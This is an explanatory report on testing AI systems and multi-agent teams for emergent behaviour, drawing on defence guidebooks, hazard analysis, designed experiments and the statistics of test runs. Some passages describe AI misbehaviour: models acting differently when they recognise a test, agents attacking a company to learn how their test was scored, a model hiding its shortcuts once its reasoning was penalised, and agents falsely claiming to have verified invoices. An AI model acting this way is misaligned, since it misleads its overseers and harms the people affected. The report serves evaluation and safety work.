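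The comparison is fair only if the versions differ in nothing but the factor being tested. In Vaid's experiments, an apparent effect of teamwork came from one sentence in the teams' instructions. A team of ten agents may also use ten times as much computation as one agent, so testers should compare it with a single agent given the same total computation.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with single AI components, then assemblies, then complete vehicles and teams of vehicles. At each stage, testers run many cheap simulated tests, set aside the conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails, and use the expensive realistic tests for the rest. The department warns that testing the assembled system is necessary but will not reveal every emergent behaviour, since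 some may arise only in complex real-world surroundings.

### Simulation and the search for failures

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions. Only a simulation can cover a useful share of them, and it does so by simplifying. If a realistic test contradicts the simulation, the simulation usually contains a wrong assumption, which testers should correct before running it again. For example, a simulation of San Francisco that assumed remote staff always answered within five seconds would never have produced the robotaxi backlog, no matter how many streets it included.

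Most randomly chosen scenarios are uneventful, so a scenario search uses each result to choose the next test. If two purchasing agents order the same part shortly before a deadline, the next test might use a shorter deadline or more agents. In red teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the system fail, often by acting as attackers.

The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). The guidebook's reason is that in many systems based on machine learning, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, so evenly spaced tests may miss severe failures that lie between them.

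Testers need a random sample of everyday tasks to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. If a red team succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts, it doesn't follow that 12% of ordinary tasks will go wrong, because the team chose attempts that it expected to succeed. Testers can learn little from a random sample about what a determined attacker could do.

### Hazard analysis of interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for dangerous interactions before anyone runs a test. It treats safety as a matter of control, so it can find accidents in which every component works as designed. The Department of Defense's September guidebook sets out four steps:

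1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the San Francisco fleet, one control action was the remote staff's confirmation that a car could cross at a dark signal. STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

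| How the confirmation could be unsafe | Possible result |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The car stays at the junction |
| It comes when the car should not cross | The car pulls out in front of an ambulance |
| It comes at the wrong time | Waiting cars block one another, as they did in the blackout |
| It applies for too long | The car crosses after the traffic has changed |

An analyst would then ask why a confirmation might come late. Possible causes include too few staff, a network fault and hundreds of cars requesting confirmation at once. Each can become a simulation scenario, and none of this would have required anyone to predict the blackout.

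The September guidebook describes Ryan Bowers and John Thomas's report on using STPA for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the analysis identified 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, the procedures for passing control between the person and the software were sometimes ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to return control safely might have been unsafe. Some of these findings may be due more to the extra expert attention than to STPA.

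STPA results depend heavily on the analysts' skill and knowledge. The method also does not estimate how likely or severe a loss would be, so a team still needs tests and impact grades to decide which scenarios matter most.

### Designed experiments

Sometimes testers know which settings might matter but cannot try every combination. An orthogonal array is a table of test runs in which, for any two settings, every combination of their values appears equally often. Here is one for a team of AI agents with six settings, each of which has two values:

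| Run | Agents | Messages | Budget | Deadline | Reviewer | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Off | Ample | Long | Yes | Cleared |
| 2 | 4 | Off | Ample | Short | No | Kept |
| 3 | 4 | On | Tight | Long | Yes | Kept |
| 4 | 4 | On | Tight | Short | No | Cleared |
| 5 | 16 | Off | Tight | Long | No | Cleared |
| 6 | 16 | Off | Tight | Short | Yes | Kept |
| 7 | 16 | On | Ample | Long | No | Kept |
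| 8 | 16 | On | Ample | Short | Yes | Cleared |

Trying every combination would take 2^6, or 64, runs, but these eight cover every pair of values. For instance, a short deadline without a reviewer appears in runs 2 and 4. The eight runs also cover 144 of the 160 possible combinations of three values. One of the missing combinations is 16 agents with messages on and a tight budget, so a failure that requires all three would not appear in these runs.

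Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, used such arrays on a simulated uncrewed boat from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The boat's mission was to find a vessel in distress. The researchers worked from a coarse scan to a fine one:

1. They defined success as detecting the vessel.
2. With the company's experts, they listed 12 factors that might affect detection, such as wind, visibility and the boat's camera.
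3. They tried two values of each factor in 16 runs, and found that six factors had an effect.
4. They chose six factors describing the weather and the other vessel, and tried five values of each in 25 runs with a low-resolution camera and 25 with a high-resolution one.
5. They ran finer arrays around the combinations that had failed or that the experts were unsure about.

In the first scan, the researchers included a distance at which they already knew the boat had trouble. As expected, detection fell from 75% of runs at the reported position to none at 5 kilometres from it. Including a known failure is good practice because a test that misses it is unlikely to find unknown ones.

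Unexpectedly, the boat did worse with the high-resolution camera, missing the vessel in seven of 25 runs, compared with one of 25 with the low-resolution camera. In some conditions, the high-resolution camera was reliable only when the vessel was within about 2 kilometres of its reported position, although the boat's design range was 4 kilometres. Haugen and colleagues suggest improving the design or using the low-resolution camera in those conditions. They add that a tester who started from the most favourable settings and changed one factor at a time would have found none of these failures.

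The whole study took 259 runs, while testing every combination would have taken 52,315. In one small region, the researchers tested all 64 combinations and found 40 failures. The eight-run array had found six failures, a similar proportion, but it identified far fewer dangerous combinations and did not show that some failures depended on several factors at once.

With the low-resolution camera, a fine scan of eight runs found a failure that disappeared when the researchers shifted the settings by as little as 0.16% of their ranges. This should worry a tester because there may be many other small spots where the camera fails, although the researchers conclude that it is robust apart from this one. If this were the only spot, eight runs would be very unlikely to hit it by chance.

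This supports the Department of Defense's warning, in the February guidebook, that designed experiments can make machine learning look more predictable than it is. Haugen and colleagues recommend their method for systems that are not safety-critical when resources are limited, and they tested it on one system from one company. For AI agents, each run in the array also needs to be repeated, because the same settings can give different results. If a combination fails 10% of the time, it has to be run 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

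### What 300 clean runs show

If a behaviour has probability p of occurring in each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if the behaviour never occurs in 300 runs, testers can put its rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When the behaviour never occurs, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without the behaviour. One occurrence in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

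A rate below 1% may still be too high. If the purchasing agents handle a million tasks a year, the behaviour could still occur almost 10,000 times a year despite the clean result. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe each occurrence is.

The calculation also assumes that every run is a fresh draw from the conditions the system will face. Often the runs have too much in common. Imagine that the 300 runs are 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If the scenario alone determines whether the behaviour occurs, there are really only 10 independent observations, and the limit is about 26%. Usually the scenario matters only partly. A rough formula for the effective number of runs is

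n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 77, and the limit is about 4%.

Groups of agents make this problem worse. 300 agents that share a message board count as one run of the group, because each may act on what the others write. Runs can also share a saved memory, a set of simulated customers or a fault in the test software.

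Testers can also miss occurrences. If a reviewer or an automated monitor notices only half of them, 300 clean runs put the true rate below 2% rather than below 1%. Testers can measure the detection rate by planting known cases and counting how many the reviewer or monitor catches.

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. It might notice that the customers have invented names, that the inbox contains nothing but the trap, or that the task resembles a published benchmark. Kumarage and colleagues suspected that recognising tests explained some of the improvement they saw in newer models. If a model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 60 of the 300 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognises all of them, the clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

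Being tested can also make AI systems behave worse. In the July 2026 incident, agents attacked a company largely to learn how their test was scored, a motive that an ordinary customer's task might not have given them. Testers can check for such effects by running the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If the results differ, they should base their estimates on the realistic runs.

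### What official guidance asks for

The US military has some of the most explicit rules on emergent behaviour. The Department of Defense's September guidebook reproduces a directive on autonomous weapons that requires realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change to the weapon requires checks that critical safety features have not degraded. The department advises applying the same principles to autonomous systems that are not weapons.

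The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test teams to characterise emergent behaviour as a system learns from the data it encounters, and to document any "unexpected or emergent behavior" to help plan later tests. They also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so the developers cannot tune a system, or a mitigation, to the data used to test it.

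The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, which is a large gap. The Department of Defense plans to extend it once test procedures for them mature. The February guidebook briefly discusses generative AI, using the example of ChatGPT's ability to write programs, which surprised its developers. It concludes that testers may need to find out which tasks a model can do reliably beyond the one they specified.

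The Department of Defense defines emergent behaviour in two ways. Its September guidebook defines it as coherent patterns in the whole system that would be hard or impossible to predict from the components. The manual defines it as unexpected behaviour that arises from the interaction of simple components. Because a known failure is no longer unexpected, a team that follows the manual's definition should take care to keep known failures on its list.

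People who work with an AI system are also part of the whole system. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US research centre for systems engineering, notes that combinations of people and AI often behave in unpredictable ways, which only specific tests can discover. It recommends building in reminders and points at which users must stop and think. A test of the whole system should check whether tired users would click through such reminders.

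The Australian government's technical standard for AI, which covers civilian agencies, separates testing for specified behaviour from testing for unintended consequences. This matches the division between confirming and searching. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, the part of the standard on testing, asks for tests throughout a system's life. Depending on what the agency is building, the tests cover anything from single units to systems made up of other systems. An agency that buys an AI product may need to install it in its own environment before formal testing starts, because the supplier's tests cannot cover the agency's other software.

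None of these documents gives a number of runs or an acceptable rate for emergent behaviour. Each organisation has to set those itself.

### Whether a mitigation works

The remote confirmations that failed in the San Francisco blackout were a safeguard, so testers have to look for emergent behaviour that a mitigation causes as well as behaviour it prevents.

The Department of Defense makes this point about runtime assurance, a safeguard that pairs a capable but less predictable model with a simpler, more dependable one. A decision module switches between them as the system runs. Testers need to check that the module detects when the capable model is unreliable and switches in time, and that the simpler model can do the job. They also need to check that the module and the two models do not produce harmful emergent behaviour together. For example, a module that switched back and forth several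 times a second could make a vehicle swerve even if both models steered well.

Some emergent harm starts with a specification that only approximates the real goal. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes emergent effects as a mismatch between what people want from the whole system and the local rewards or observations that guide each agent. It demonstrates such effects in two simple grid worlds and proposes adjusting the local settings when nobody can redesign the whole system.

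For example, suppose two purchasing agents share a warehouse with space for 100 pallets. Each agent normally orders 40 pallets and saves $300 if it orders 60. If both order 60, each agent's score improves by $300, but the company has to rent extra space for $1,000 and loses $400 overall. The company could correct the specification by charging each agent for the extra space that its own order makes necessary. An agent that sees the other's order for 60 pallets will then order 40, and the company saves $300.

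The correction has to pass a test in which both agents order at the same moment, because each may assume that the other will take 40, and the warehouse would then overflow again. A test in which one agent orders after the other would miss this failure. Testers should also check that the agents still buy enough parts, since an agent trying to avoid the charge may order too little.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to reduce a dangerous capability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the model was still far more capable of hacking than its predecessor, which had scored only 33%.

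The removal would pass a binary test of whether it lowered the score, but the remaining capability might still exceed a set limit, and that limit is more relevant to the decision to release. Testers would also want to know whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge with a search tool or further training. They should also check how much defensive skill the model lost, because people use the same knowledge to find and repair flaws.

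A mitigation can also remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that counted only the mentions would have overestimated how well the training worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

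Testers should therefore retest the behaviour itself, not its visible sign. For shortcuts, they should examine the work the model submits. For the purchasing agents, they should check the bank's record of payments, because an agent can write that it has verified an invoice without doing so. If the visible sign improves much more than the behaviour, the mitigation has probably trained the system to hide the behaviour.

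After any mitigation, testers should also repeat the tests of wanted behaviour, because a mitigation can reduce harm by blocking useful work. For example, the easiest way to stop agents from approving fraudulent invoices is to stop them from approving any invoices, including legitimate ones. For a fair comparison, testers should use the same tasks before and after the change, report the harm and the useful work side by side, and include new tasks that the mitigation's designers have not seen.

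### Monitoring after release

Even a good set of tests describes a system only at the time of testing. The Department of Defense calls test results a "snapshot" if a system continues to learn in use. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change could be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. A system can also gradually forget how to handle rare but important situations because it mostly encounters common ones.

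A system that learns in use changes without a new version number. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore asks agencies to find out from the developer or supplier whether a system learns this way, and to monitor it more closely if it does. Even in systems that don't, a small change in data or settings can have large effects, so the Digital Transformation Agency calls for more thorough retesting than for ordinary software.

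Which results a change makes invalid depends on what the tests measured. For a team of AI agents, testers could use a table like this:

| Change | Results that no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | All results, until new tests confirm them |
| More agents, or new links between them | Results for the group, but not those for a single agent |
| A new tool or permission | Estimates of what the agents can do and how severe the harm could be |
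| A change to a safeguard | The residual risk |
| Different users, tasks or surroundings | Rates measured under the old conditions |

The last row matters even if nobody changes the system. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless vehicle built for American roads that has to operate in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Many of its test results would not apply there, even though its software would be the same.

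After a change, a team can at first repeat only the tests that the change is most likely to affect and a random sample of the others. If the sample gives different results, the team should repeat the whole set. It should not combine 300 clean runs of the old version with 300 of the new one to claim a limit of 0.5%, because the two versions may have different rates.

Monitoring also covers far more runs than any test before release, so it can reveal rarer behaviour. It has to record enough detail for someone to reconstruct how several agents interacted.

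The Department of Defense's manual requires a plan for noticing changes in a system or its surroundings that call for new tests. Test organisations must also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system and the ability to return to an earlier version. Someone needs the authority to use these measures. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board but let the run continue, and Hugging Face shut the agents out two weeks later.
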